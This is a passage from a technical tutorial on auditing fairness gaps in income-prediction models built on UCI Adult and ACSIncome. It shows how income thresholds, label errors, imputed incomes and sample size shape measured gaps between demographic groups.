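where the difference is an average of how far each group lies from the overall figure. In the three-tier example the first factor is 66% and the second is 10.5 points, so the minimum is 6.9 points, which is also exactly what the model has. A model that is slightly worse than the best possible predictor may fall a little below the minimum, but the closer a model gets to the best, the less room it has to do so. Improving a model beyond a certain point therefore cannot remove this gap.

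Their experiments on UCI Adult support this. They trained logistic regression on 80% of the records and split people into tenths by score. In every tenth, the 95% confidence intervals for the actual share of high earners overlapped between women and men, and between racial groups, even when the model did not get sex or race as an input. As they added training records, the calibration gap shrank, and for race it approached zero. The gap between groups in average score, among people with the same true label, did not shrink.

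This is good evidence that the gap did not persist because of too few records. It is weaker evidence that the type of model was not responsible, because the main experiment used only logistic regression, which might miss some pattern no matter how many records it is trained on.

### Estimate the expected gap for a real model

The true probabilities are unknown in a real dataset, but an analyst can use a strong model's scores in their place:

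1. Score people who were not in the training data, and check that the scores are calibrated in each group.
2. In each group, add up the scores of everyone above the cutoff and divide by the sum of all the scores. This is the true positive rate that the scores imply. For group A it is (400 × 0.8) / 470, or 68%.
3. Compare the implied rate with the measured one. A difference larger than the margin of error means that the scores are wrong for that group, and recalibrating them may close part of the gap.

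If the implied and measured true positive rates agree, the gap is the one that these scores should produce, but better scores might produce a smaller one. Suppose the job records used the same code for group B's top and bottom tiers. A model could then score all 700 people in those tiers at 20%, which is correct on average because 140 of them are high earners. The middle tier would keep its 40%. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, and the implied and measured rates would agree at zero. The gap with group A would be 68 points, with 37 coming from the unequal jobs and 31 from the coding.

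Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of merging to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. A bank that scored applicants only by postal code could have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. They point out that a developer can also cause the same problem by accident, by leaving out a useful feature.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, estimate the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach on a given dataset while keeping a chosen gap below a limit, assuming unlimited data and computing power. The difference between this ceiling and a real model's accuracy is the most that better methods could still gain. On standard datasets such as UCI Adult, they find that the best existing methods for reducing gaps already come close to the ceiling, so a new algorithm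 would achieve little there. The ceiling is lower when one group has more missing entries than another. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the data as well, although filling in the entries could raise the ceiling.

### Four kinds of model on the California data

A simpler check is to train several very different models and see whether the gap changes. If one type of model misrepresents a group's incomes, another type will probably not make the same mistake. The appendix of *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* reports this comparison on the 2018 California ACSIncome data. Each model was trained on 117,399 people and tested on 78,266 others, using nine features that included sex but not race. The gap is again between the most and least favoured of five racial and ethnic groups.

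| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 82.2% | 35.3 points |
| Logistic regression | 81.8% | 36.1 points |
| Random forest | 79.3% | 33.0 points |
| One small decision tree | 74.7% | 31.8 points |

The small tree asks at most three questions about each person and is 7 points less accurate than logistic regression, but all four gaps lie between 32 and 36 points. The gap therefore probably comes mainly from the data rather than from a weakness of one model type.

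But the data alone do not determine the size of the gap. Giving the boosted trees each person's race as well left their accuracy at 82.2% but raised the gap to 40.5 points. Weighting people differently in training, so that race and income were no longer related, lowered accuracy to 81.7% and the gap to 29.0 points. The three versions of the method are within about half a point of each other in accuracy, but their gaps range from 29 to 41 points. On UCI Adult, the four standard models also agree less closely in relative terms, with gaps between white and non-white people ranging from 6.2 points for the small tree to 9.5 for the boosted trees.

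These are also demographic parity gaps, so the comparison does not show whether the four models miss high earners at similar rates in each group.

A more serious limit is that all four models learned from the same label and features. In another run, the researchers changed the training labels of 40% of the high earners in the group with the lowest base rate, marking them as lower earners, and then trained boosted trees that also used race. The gap rose from 40.5 to 52.5 points, while accuracy on the correct test labels fell only from 82.2% to 80.9%. If the survey had recorded incomes this badly, the test labels would also have been wrong, and different types of model would probably have agreed on the inflated gap. A missing feature or a shortage of records for one group could skew the results of all four models in the same way.

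## Check how "high income" was defined

The four models in the California comparison all learned from the same label, so their agreement is not evidence that the label is sound. ACSIncome labels a person "yes" when their total income in the survey file exceeds 50,000. The threshold is open to question, and so is the income figure, which covers more than wages and sometimes comes from a different person's record.

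### The same people at four thresholds

In the three-tier example, group A has 300 people in bottom-tier jobs, 300 in the middle tier and 400 in the top tier, while group B has 600, 300 and 100. To see the effect of the threshold, suppose the analyst now has everyone's income in dollars and can change the threshold. The first table gives the share of each tier that earns more than the threshold. Within each tier, this share is still the same for both groups.

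| Income threshold | Bottom tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| $30,000 | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| $50,000 | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| $100,000 | 1% | 5% | 30% |

The best possible predictor again answers "above" for any tier where the chance is over 50%, with these results:

| Income threshold | Base rate, A | Base rate, B | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap |
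|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 84.2% | 72.8% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| $30,000 | 75.5% | 60.5% | 82% | 55% | 27 points |
| $50,000 | 47.0% | 26.0% | 68% | 31% | 37 points |
| $100,000 | 13.8% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Everyone's job and pay are the same in every row. At $20,000 the predictor classifies everyone as above the threshold, and at $100,000 it classifies nobody as above it, so the gap in true positive rates disappears in both cases. Real data have thousands of combinations of features instead of three tiers, so a real gap changes more gradually, but for the same reason.

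### Moving the threshold on the 1994 data

UCI Adult's $50,000 income threshold was high for its time. The median income in the United States in 1994 was $26,000, and Ding and colleagues place $50,000 at the 76th percentile of all incomes, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A standard logistic regression trained on UCI Adult is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Ding and colleagues call the higher accuracy for these two groups unusual, since models often do worse for historically disadvantaged groups.

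Most of the difference in accuracy between groups comes from where the income threshold falls in each group's income distribution, because the threshold's percentile is also the accuracy of always answering "no". The logistic regression makes about 38% fewer errors than that baseline overall, 28% fewer for Black people and 34% fewer for women.

Ding and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the threshold, using their rebuilt version of the data, which keeps incomes in dollars. They varied the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000, and at each value they trained gradient-boosted trees on 32,094 people and tested them on 13,755 others. Accuracy varied substantially with the threshold, as did the gaps between men and women in the share predicted to have a high income and in the true positive rate. They conclude that a $50,000 threshold understates the gaps in many cases.

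They then applied three standard methods for equalising the groups and report three findings:

- The price of equality depends on the threshold. Near $25,000, equalising either measure costs much more accuracy than it does near $50,000.
- The two goals conflict to different degrees. When one of the methods equalised the share of men and women predicted to have a high income, the gap in true positive rates rose steadily as the threshold rose.
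- At high thresholds there are few high earners left, so the confidence intervals for the true positive rate become too wide for a useful comparison of the methods. At $50,000 the test set has only about 500 high-earning women, and every step upwards removes some of them.

The model in this experiment had only five trees, each at most five levels deep. A stronger model might give a somewhat different curve, but I doubt it would be flat, since even the best possible predictor has a gap that depends on the threshold.

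### $50,000 in 1994 and in 2018

ACSIncome uses the same $50,000 threshold as UCI Adult, but prices rose between the two datasets. The US Consumer Price Index averaged 148.2 in 1994 and 251.1 in 2018, so $50,000 in 1994 had the buying power of about $84,700 in 2018, or nearer $87,000 if the starting point is 1993, the year the March 1994 interviews asked about. ACSIncome's threshold is worth about $29,500 in 1994 money, not far above that year's median. The $50,000 threshold separates roughly the top quarter of earners from everyone else in UCI Adult, and the top 37% of workers in ACSIncome.

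The definition of high income affects the comparison that Ding and colleagues use to argue that more records do not necessarily shrink the gap. In the 1994 data, the boosted trees identified 58.0% of high-earning white people and 46.5% of high-earning Black people, a gap of 11.5 points, compared with 14.8 points in the 2018 data. But the threshold fell by about 40% in real terms between the two datasets, and the surveys are different, so the comparison can't show how the gap would have changed at a constant threshold. An analyst could find out by retraining on the 2018 data with a threshold of about $85,000 or one at the 76th percentile. The second option also allows for growth in real incomes.

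A fixed income threshold loses real value over shorter periods too. Ding and colleagues trained models on 2014 data and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, and the demographic parity gap between white and Black people barely changed. Prices rose about 6% over those years, so the fixed threshold may explain some of the lost accuracy.

A $50,000 threshold also means different things in different states. *Smallset Timelines* (2022), which studies how decisions in preparing data affect results, replaced $50,000 with the median of each state's sample in the 2015 American Community Survey. The medians were $31,100 in Utah, $36,000 in California and $45,000 in Connecticut. At $50,000, a worker in Utah has to earn about 60% more than the state's typical worker to count as a high earner, and a worker in Connecticut only about 11% more. That alone could make two states' gaps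 differ.

### What counts as income

The ACSIncome label is based on total income, not just pay. Total income also includes self-employment income, interest, dividends, rent and royalties, Social Security, Supplemental Security Income, public assistance, pensions, and other sources, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income Questions* page. A retired surgeon who works two hours a week and draws a $90,000 pension counts as high-income in this dataset. The model's inputs include the surgeon's age, occupation and hours, but not the pension. If one group has more income from pensions and investments than another, its labels will be harder to predict from facts about jobs. The survey file also gives wages and salaries separately, so an analyst interested in pay can rebuild the label from those.

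Some of these sources are also less reliable than wages. In the *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report*, Posey, Unrath and colleagues (2023) name retirement income, investment and rental income, self-employment and public assistance as more prone to misreporting and confusion. On a sample of 120,000 addresses, they tested replacing the current question about the past 12 months with one about the last calendar year. The test was preparation for using government records to replace or supplement people's answers. If the Census Bureau makes these changes, labels from later years will not be strictly comparable with those from 2018.

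The survey asks about the past 12 months and runs all year, so someone who answers in January 2018 mostly reports income from 2017. The Census Bureau supplies a factor of about 1.013 to convert amounts in the 2018 file to 2018 dollars, but the ACSIncome label compares the unadjusted amount with $50,000. Applying the factor would change the label from "no" to "yes" for everyone recorded between about $49,350 and $50,000. That range is narrow, but it includes people who reported exactly $50,000, which is a likely answer from anyone who rounds.

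Top-coding replaces extreme incomes with a cap to protect privacy. It doesn't affect a yes-or-no label for high income, because the cap in the American Community Survey file is $4,209,995, far above any threshold an analyst would use. It matters only when the label is the dollar amount.

### Incomes that other people supplied

Many people do not answer survey questions about their earnings. *Trouble in the Tails* (Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues, 2019) puts this non-response at about 20% in the American Community Survey. In the annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, the source of UCI Adult, it had reached 25% by 2015, or 43% counting people who skipped the whole supplement.

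The Census Bureau fills in a missing income amount from a donor, a person with similar recorded characteristics who did answer. The Bureau warns that this can bias estimates if people who do not answer differ from those who do. The ACSIncome filters keep filled-in incomes, so perhaps a fifth of its labels are based at least partly on another person's earnings.

Bollinger and colleagues checked who fails to answer by linking survey records to the earnings that employers and the self-employed had reported for tax. They had survey records for about 508,000 workers from 2006 to 2011 and could link most of them. Very low and very high earners were the least likely to answer. Among men, non-response was about 27% in the lowest-paid tenth, 18% in the upper middle and 32% in the top 1%. Women's rates followed the same pattern but varied less. The averages also imply that about 28% of Black workers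 and 22% of white workers did not answer.

Donor incomes are therefore too high at the bottom and too low at the top, and the survey understates inequality. At the $50,000 threshold, the greater concern may be which characteristics the Bureau uses to choose donors. Bollinger and colleagues note that union members mostly receive the earnings of non-union donors because the matching ignores union status. Similarly, if a model learns a real income pattern in a detailed occupation, that may not improve its measured accuracy for people whose donors came from a broader category.

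Even when there is an answer, it often comes from someone else in the household. In the same data, another person reported the earnings of 54% of men and 42% of women. These stand-ins understated men's earnings by about 6% and women's by about 1.4%. If every stand-in made that error, men who earned between $50,000 and about $53,200 would appear below the threshold, as would women who earned between $50,000 and about $50,700. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that such reports make the average pay gap between otherwise similar men and women look about 14% smaller.

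Social expectations also affect how people report earnings. Heggeness and Murray-Close, in *Manning Up and Womaning Down*, compared married couples' survey answers with their tax records. Couples in which the wife earned just more than the husband were 15.9 percentage points more likely to understate her relative earnings than couples in which she earned just less. In the paper's 2018 version, husbands' survey earnings were 2.9 percentage points higher relative to their tax records when their wives earned more than they did, and wives' were 1.5 points lower when they earned more than their husbands.

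All these measurements come from the Current Population Survey, so they apply more directly to UCI Adult than to ACSIncome, but they date from well after 1994.

Some people are also missing from the data. Cai and Baker, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, estimate that the Current Population Survey misses roughly 13% of people overall and over 30% of young Black men. The survey's weights assume that the missing people resemble participants of the same age, sex and race, and Cai and Baker present evidence that they may not. The problem grew during the pandemic. The U.S. Census Bureau (2024) found that, starting in 2020, people who answered that survey had higher earnings than those who did not. The U.S. Census Bureau (2021) also reported more non-response bias in the 2020 American Community Survey, even after weighting, so the 2020 data are a poor choice for studying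 a gap between groups.

### How wrong labels produce a gap

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 300 real high earners. In each group, a model correctly identifies 240 of them and wrongly places 70 of the 700 lower earners above the threshold, so both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. The survey records group A correctly, but in group B it misclassifies a random tenth of the high earners and of the lower earners, so 30 high earners appear as lower earners and 70 lower earners appear as high earners.

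The file now contains 340 "high earners" in group B. The model correctly identifies 216 of the 270 real ones and wrongly identifies 7 of the 70 who are mislabeled. Its measured true positive rate is therefore 223/340, or 66%, and an analyst would report a 14-point gap even though the model treats the two groups identically.

In general, when the errors are unrelated to the model's predictions,

measured TPR = (TPR × *c* + FPR × *w*) / (*c* + *w*)

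where *c* is the number of high earners with a correct label and *w* is the number of lower earners whom the file wrongly lists as high earners. The measured rate is an average of the real true positive rate and the much lower false positive rate. Errors in the opposite direction, when a high earner appears as a lower earner, leave the measured true positive rate alone and raise the false positive rate. Understated earnings for men would therefore tend to make the model look too generous to men.

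Label errors can produce a gap in measured true positive rates even when they are equally common in both groups, because a group with a low base rate has more lower earners to mislabel for each real high earner. For example, a model might have a real true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, the measured true positive rate is 72% for a group with a base rate of 30% and 58% for a group with a base rate of 10%.

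Random errors probably exaggerate the effect. Real errors are more common among people close to the threshold, and donors resemble the people whose incomes they replace, so a wrong "yes" will often go to someone the model also scores as a likely high earner.

An analyst can test part of this by repeating the measurement without the answers that the Bureau filled in, which the American Community Survey file flags. If the gap hardly changes, donor incomes are probably not the cause. But dropping these people changes who is in the test, because Black workers and people with very high or very low pay are more likely to be dropped. The flags don't show how accurate the filled-in answers are. To check that, *The Accuracy of Imputations in the American Community Survey* (Aughinbaugh, Groen and Rothstein, 2025) compares them with the same people's answers to another survey. UCI Adult's public file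 has no flags, so repeating the measurement this way is impossible there.

### Dollars instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no label treats incomes of $51,000 and $400,000 as the same and incomes of $49,000 and $51,000 as opposites. Predicting the amount avoids both problems and lets an analyst apply any threshold afterwards, but it requires other choices, such as how to scale income. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) predicts the logarithm of income for Californians in the 2018 survey, so a rise from $10,000 to $20,000 counts as much as one from $100,000 to $200,000. It measures the gap between groups as the distance between their whole distributions of predictions. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* uses dollars, sets negative incomes to zero and caps the top 1%.

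The size of the income gap depends on whether it is measured in dollars or as a percentage. In that paper's data, Black Californians earned about $19,000, or 27%, less on average than white Californians. If everyone's income rose by 10%, the gap would grow in dollars but stay the same as a percentage.

Using dollar incomes also showed that a gap can look closed when it is not. The paper simulated a programme that had money for 30% of the population, chose people by predicted income and had to give white and Black people equal average benefits. The benefits were equal when measured with predicted incomes, but when measured with the incomes people had reported, about 34% of the original gap remained in California and 36% in Texas.

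Anyone who replaces ACSIncome's ready-made label with dollar incomes risks repeating the same paper's mistake of matching incomes to the wrong people. A model trained on such a table would learn almost nothing and give everybody similar predictions, so an audit could find hardly any demographic parity gap. Taking the incomes from the software's own filtering step fixed the mistake and restored the expected correlations with education and hours worked, first in California and then in Texas. A stricter check is to convert the dollars back into a yes-or-no label at $50,000 and confirm that it matches the software's label for every person.

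### When pay stands in for something else

Income may be the wrong thing to predict even if it is measured perfectly. Suppose an employer wants to find good engineers, and two groups of 1,000 applicants each include 400 who would do the job well. Past employers have paid 360 of the good engineers in group A more than the threshold, but only 240 of those in group B, and no other applicants earn that much. A model that perfectly predicts who earns more than the threshold has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups and perfect calibration. But an employer who used it to choose applicants would find 90% of the good engineers in group A and 60% of those in group B.

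No check against the income label could reveal this 30-point gap, because the census does not record ability. The hiring audit that treats an income above $50,000 as passing to the next round has the same weakness. It can show whether a method detects a gap in predicted pay, but not whether a hiring decision would be fair.

Lending has a similar problem. Repayment depends on debts, rent, dependants and job security as well as income, and the label covers only 12 months of income. Someone with a $55,000 income and large debts may be a worse risk than someone who earns $45,000 and owes nothing. Lenders have a better label, whether past borrowers repaid, but only for the people they approved.

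A $50,000 threshold is too high to show who might need public assistance. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) motivates its experiment on UCI Adult by noting that federal money for food, health care, job training and housing depends on income estimates. Of the 10,771 women in the training file, it counts 1,179 with incomes above $50,000. The other 9,592 all have the same label, whether they earned $5,000 or $45,000, but an assistance programme would need to distinguish between those incomes. Such programmes also usually consider household income and size, while the label describes one person's income.

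### Checks to run

- Retrain and re-measure at several thresholds, including the median, and report the gap as a curve with the number of high earners in each group at each point.
- Before comparing two years, convert the threshold to the same year's prices or use the same percentile in both. Before comparing states, try each state's own median.
- Change the rule from "above $50,000" to "at least $50,000" and apply the inflation factor. A gap that moves noticeably depends on how people round.
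- If the question is about pay, rebuild the label from wages and salaries alone.
- Repeat the measurement without the people whose incomes the Census Bureau filled in, and report how many people from each group this removes.
- After attaching dollar incomes, confirm that they reproduce the original yes-or-no label for everyone.
- Write down the decision that the model is meant to support and the outcome that matters for it. If that outcome is not income, look for data on it, and until then describe the model only as a predictor of income.

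## Test whether too few records cause the gap

Even with a sound label, a model can do badly on a group because its training data contain too few of that group's members, or too few who earn above the threshold. An analyst can test this by training the model on part of the data, then adding the remaining records back in stages, retraining and measuring each group's errors at each stage. If the gap between groups is still shrinking quickly when all the records are back, more records would probably shrink it further.

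### The three-part formula

Chen and colleagues imagine training the same type of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size, and averaging a group's error rate over all those models. They prove that the average is a sum of the three kinds of error defined earlier:

group's error = irreducible error + fit error + sampling variance

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives the gap:

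gap = difference in irreducible error + difference in fit error + difference in sampling variance

New features lower the irreducible error, a different type of model lowers the fit error, and more records lower the sampling variance. The group differences in these three parts can have opposite signs, so a small gap may hide two large differences that cancel. If the groups differ in irreducible error, closing the gap with the same features requires making the model worse than the best possible predictor for at least one group. Chen and colleagues argue that most methods for equalising error rates do this.

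For yes-or-no predictions, the sampling variance in the sum can differ from the error that instability adds. A middle-tier worker from the three-tier example has a 40% chance of earning above the threshold. The best prediction is "below", which is wrong 40% of the time. Suppose that 20% of the retrained models predict "above" because of quirks in their samples. The average error is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%, so instability adds 4 points. The formula reaches the same total by counting 20 points of sampling variance and only 24 points of irreducible error. It multiplies the 40% by 0.6, the share of models that make the best prediction minus the share that do not. If most of the retrained models predicted "above", the sampling variance would be subtracted, because the models that disagreed with the majority would be making the best prediction.

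Having too few records can also lower the share of high earners a model misses. The best predictor misses every high earner in the middle tier, while the unstable models find one in five of them, so more records would raise the false negative rate for this tier. An analyst therefore has to measure whether a shortage widens the gap.

### How to run the test

1. Set aside at least 20% of the records for testing, with enough high earners from each group to measure the gap.
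2. Draw training samples of increasing size from the rest, for example 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000, keeping the groups in their original proportions. Choose the model's settings afresh at each size, since settings that suit 30,000 records may overfit 1,000.
3. Repeat with new random splits (50 times, in the study described below) and average each group's false negative and false positive rates at each size.
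4. For each group and each rate, fit the curve error = *a*·*n*^(−*b*) + *c*, where *n* is the number of training records.
5. Compare the values of *c*, the error that remains with unlimited data. Their difference is the part of the gap that no quantity of similar records would remove.

In the curve, *a* sets how much extra error comes from having few records, and *b* sets how fast that extra error shrinks as records are added. Chen and colleagues chose this shape because the errors of many types of model fall this way as training data grow.

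Suppose that the false negative rate is 1·*n*^(−0.5) + 0.36 for group A and 3·*n*^(−0.5) + 0.40 for group B:

| Training records | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.2% | 49.5% | 10.3 points |
| 10,000 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 points |
| 100,000 | 36.3% | 40.9% | 4.6 points |
| Unlimited | 36.0% | 40.0% | 4.0 points |

Suppose an analyst with 10,000 records finds a 6-point gap in error rates, and 2 of those points come from having too few records. Ten times as many records would remove only 1.4 points.

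The remaining error *c* combines fit error and irreducible error, and the curve does not show how much comes from each. Repeating the test with a more flexible model helps separate them, because the irreducible error is the same for both models. If *c* falls for group B, the decrease was fit error.

The weak point of the method is that *c* lies beyond the data. When each sample is ten times the size of the last, an analyst can calculate it by hand from three error rates *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃:

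*c* = *e*₃ − (*e*₂ − *e*₃)/(*r* − 1), where *r* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/(*e*₂ − *e*₃)

For group B this gives 40%. If the middle measurement were one point too high, at 44%, the result would be about 37%, and if it were one point too low, about 41%. The gap at unlimited data could therefore appear to be 1 point or 5. Chen and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with invented data whose irreducible error they knew, training on up to 131,072 records.

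Fitting a curve to each group is also safer than fitting one to the gap itself. Two such curves can cross up to twice, so a shrinking gap may pass through zero and reopen in the other direction.

### The 2018 study of UCI Adult

Chen and colleagues ran this test on the 32,561 records in UCI Adult's training file. They trained a random forest on 80% of the records without giving it the person's sex, and tested it on the rest:

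| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 38.8% ± 2.6 | 44.8% ± 6.4 |
| False positive rate | 11.1% ± 1.1 | 3.3% ± 0.8 |

The gap in false negative rates is 6.0 points, with a combined margin of error of about 6.9 points, so this one test does not establish that the forest has a higher false negative rate for women. The learning curves are steadier because each point is an average over 50 splits, although all the splits reuse the same file.

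As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap in false negative rates fell by 40%. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data leaves an estimated gap of about 4 points in false negative rates and about 8 points in false positive rates. Logistic regression and decision trees gave similar results.

The gap in false negative rates was 6 points on the nearly full file and its limit is 4 points, which suggests that a shortage of records caused roughly a third of the gap. This estimate is loose because *c* is so sensitive. The gap in false positive rates was already 7.8 points, about the same as its limit, so a shortage explains none of it. Unequal base rates would produce such a gap anyway.

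The study also used three methods to estimate the irreducible error for each sex. One measures how often a person's nearest neighbours, the people in the data with the most similar features, have a different label. The other two measure how far apart the groups of high and lower earners are.

| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 29% | at most 13% |
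| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.1% to 4.0% | 0.1% to 2.7% |

The estimates of irreducible error are higher for men, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it may contribute substantially to the gap in total error. But the methods contradict each other, because men's irreducible error cannot be both at least 10% and at most 4%. The estimates also concern total error, which is higher for men partly because the share of men with high incomes is closer to half, so they do not explain why the model misses a larger share of high-earning women.

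To find where the gap was concentrated, the researchers split people by one feature at a time. Among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample, the forest missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, a gap of 25.5 points. In all other occupations it missed 54.3% of the women and 46.1% of the men, a gap of 8.2 points. These figures probably come from a different run than the overall rates, since they would average to the overall 44.8% for women only if nearly three quarters of high-earning women were managers.

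Chen and colleagues suggest that the features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might help. A simpler possibility is that the file has few high-earning women managers to learn from. A learning curve for managers alone would help distinguish these explanations.

### Fifty thousand records against 1.6 million

The best-known evidence that more records do not close the gap comes from Ding and colleagues. They measured a gap between white and Black workers of 11.5 points with 49,531 records from 1994 and 14.8 points with 1,599,229 records from 2018.

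Ding and colleagues contrast this with face recognition. After researchers showed that commercial systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, IBM retrained its model on a more diverse set of images and reported a tenfold drop in error for that group. A photograph of a face usually contains enough information to determine the correct answer, so with enough data the error can approach zero for everyone, but a census record leaves out much of what determines a person's pay. Ding and colleagues conjecture that a well-tuned ensemble of trees is already close to the best possible predictor on their data. If so, extra records could do little to improve its predictions.

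The argument about missing information is convincing, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of records, because the year, the survey, the features and the real value of the threshold also changed. Any of these changes could have widened the gap while the extra records narrowed it.

The 1994 figure is also imprecise. UCI Adult, which is nearly the same file as the reconstruction, has fewer than 1,100 non-white high earners and even fewer Black ones. If a third of the Black high earners were in the test set, the margin of error for the Black true positive rate alone would be at least 5 points. The two gaps differ by only 3.3 points, so the data do not show that the gap grew.

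To test the effect of sample size, an analyst could use only the 2018 data and train one model on a random 50,000 records and another on all the available training records, then test both on the same people. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt ran an experiment on UCI Adult that varied only the size of the training set, and the gap in average scores did not shrink as the set grew.

### Variation between retrained models

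A learning curve averages over many models, but most published gaps come from one model or a handful. To study how much the choice of training sample matters, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, drew 101 random samples with replacement from the same training records, so some people appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. They trained a model on each sample and compared the models' predictions for the same test people.

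Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of these models agree about a person. If *k* of the 101 models predict "above", it is

1 − 2·*k*·(101 − *k*) / (101 × 100)

Self-consistency runs from about 0.5, where the models split evenly, to 1, where they all agree. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the models split almost evenly. In UCI Adult, most people scored above 0.9, although the models disagreed more often about men than about women.

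Cooper and colleagues conclude that most standard fairness datasets are close to fair once analysts account for this variation, even without a correction. UCI Adult is one of two exceptions. Their conclusion suggests that many published gaps arise by chance in training.

The error rates behind that conclusion need converting first. In the paper's tables, each group's false positive and false negative rates add up to its total error, so they are shares of the whole group. A false negative rate should be a share of the high earners. The tables also give the share of each group predicted to be above the threshold, so the rates can be converted. Among women in UCI Adult, the random forests predicted 9.8% to be above the threshold, including 3.7% who were actually below it, and missed 5.3% who were above it. High earners were therefore 9.8 − 3.7 + 5.3 = 11.4% of the women, and the forests missed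 5.3/11.4, or 46%, of them.

| Data and model | Missed high earners as a share of the whole group | Missed high earners as a share of high earners |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, random forest | women 5.3%, men 11.6% | women 46%, men 37% |
| California ACSIncome, random forest | women 9.6%, men 12.4% | women 28%, men 27% |
| California ACSIncome, random forest | non-white 10.7%, white 11.4% | non-white 30%, white 26% |
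| California ACSIncome, logistic regression | non-white 11.6%, white 11.6% | non-white 32%, white 26% |

In the last row, a gap of zero becomes 6 points. The same conversion for logistic regression on COMPAS raises the gap in false positive rates from 2 points to about 8 (29% for non-white defendants and 21% for white defendants). The claim that most gaps vanish is therefore much weaker than it looks. The converted UCI Adult figures are close to those of Chen and colleagues and are averages over many retrained models, so an unlucky training sample does not explain the gap in UCI Adult.

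The warning about single models still holds for small datasets. On the California data, with 195,665 people, the average rates varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points between random splits into training and test records, but on a credit dataset with 690 people they often varied by several points.

As a remedy, Cooper and colleagues also propose combining the 101 models and giving no prediction when self-consistency is below 0.75, so at least 87 models have to agree for a prediction to be made. On UCI Adult, this left 11% of women and 28% of men without a prediction. The tabulated gap in false negatives fell from 6.3 to 4.1 points, but after conversion to shares of high earners, the gap between women and men grew from about 10 points to 17. The combined model still missed about 46% of the high-earning women for whom it made a prediction, while the figure for men fell from 37% to 29%.

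An analyst can use the resampling without the remedy by retraining the model many times and reporting the average gap and its range. If one model shows a large gap but the average is near zero, that model's gap was due to chance. But predictions can be consistent and still wrong for lack of data, as when a file has so few high-earning women that nearly every model places them below the threshold. A learning curve can reveal this shortage when resampling does not.

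### More records for one group, copies and separate models

A learning curve that keeps the groups in their original proportions tests whether there are too few records overall, but not whether the smaller group has too few relative to the larger one. Even if the smaller group has plenty of records, a simple model that has to fit everyone with one pattern will fit the larger group better. Adding records for only the smaller group might help with that, but adding records in the same proportions would not.

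Chen and colleagues show the difference on 13,244 book reviews, where a model predicted the rating from the text. Books by women made up 18% of the reviews, and the average squared error was 0.358 for their books and 0.224 for books by men. Adding reviews of both kinds lowered both errors but left a gap. The researchers then held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the same 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

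They conclude that collecting more reviews of women's books might remove the gap. The experiment exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because it discarded most of the reviews of men's books, which probably raised the error for men. It also used linear regression, while the errors above come from a random forest. An analyst with the national ACSIncome data could run a better version by holding the number of white workers fixed and adding Black workers from the same states.

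A small group can still have a low error. In the same paper's hospital data, Hispanic patients were 3.4% of the total but had the lowest error of five ethnic groups in predictions of who would die, lower than White patients, who were 70.8%.

When new records are unavailable, analysts often oversample, which means copying existing ones. Suppose an analyst includes every high-earning woman three times. Among 100 women with a 30% chance of a high income, the 30 high earners become 90, while the 70 lower earners stay at 70. A model that can use sex will learn a probability of 90/160, or 56%, and place all of these women above the 50% cutoff. Lowering the cutoff for women to 25% would have had the same effect without any copies.

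Copying only the high-earning women in the training data lowers the false negative rate for women, but it raises their false positive rate and leaves the scores uncalibrated. The copies contain no new information about women's incomes, so closing the gap this way is not evidence that there were too few records. Copying all women equally does not distort the probabilities, and it gives errors on women more weight in training. That can help when the type of model is too simple to fit both groups. The analyst should split off the test set before copying, or the same woman may appear in both the training and test data.

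Training a separate model for each group avoids trade-offs between the groups, but gives each model fewer records. In preliminary runs, Chen and colleagues found that separate models raised the error rates of both groups. Men's and women's incomes evidently follow similar enough patterns that each group's records help predict the other's incomes. With 1.6 million records the increase in error would be smaller, so an analyst should repeat the comparison at that size.

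### Records from other places

An analyst studying Black workers in a small state might add Black workers from elsewhere. Whether this helps depends on how similar the places are. Ding and colleagues compared one set of boosted trees trained on the whole country with separate models for each state:

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap, white and Black |
|---|---|---|
| One national model | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
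| A model for each state | 82.8% | 16.9 points |

Each state's model was trained on a small fraction of the national data, yet together the state models were more accurate than the national model and had a slightly smaller gap. The national model's inputs do not include a person's state, so for this task training on local records helped more than training on extra records. When a model was tested outside the state where it was trained, accuracy and the gap changed unpredictably, in either direction.

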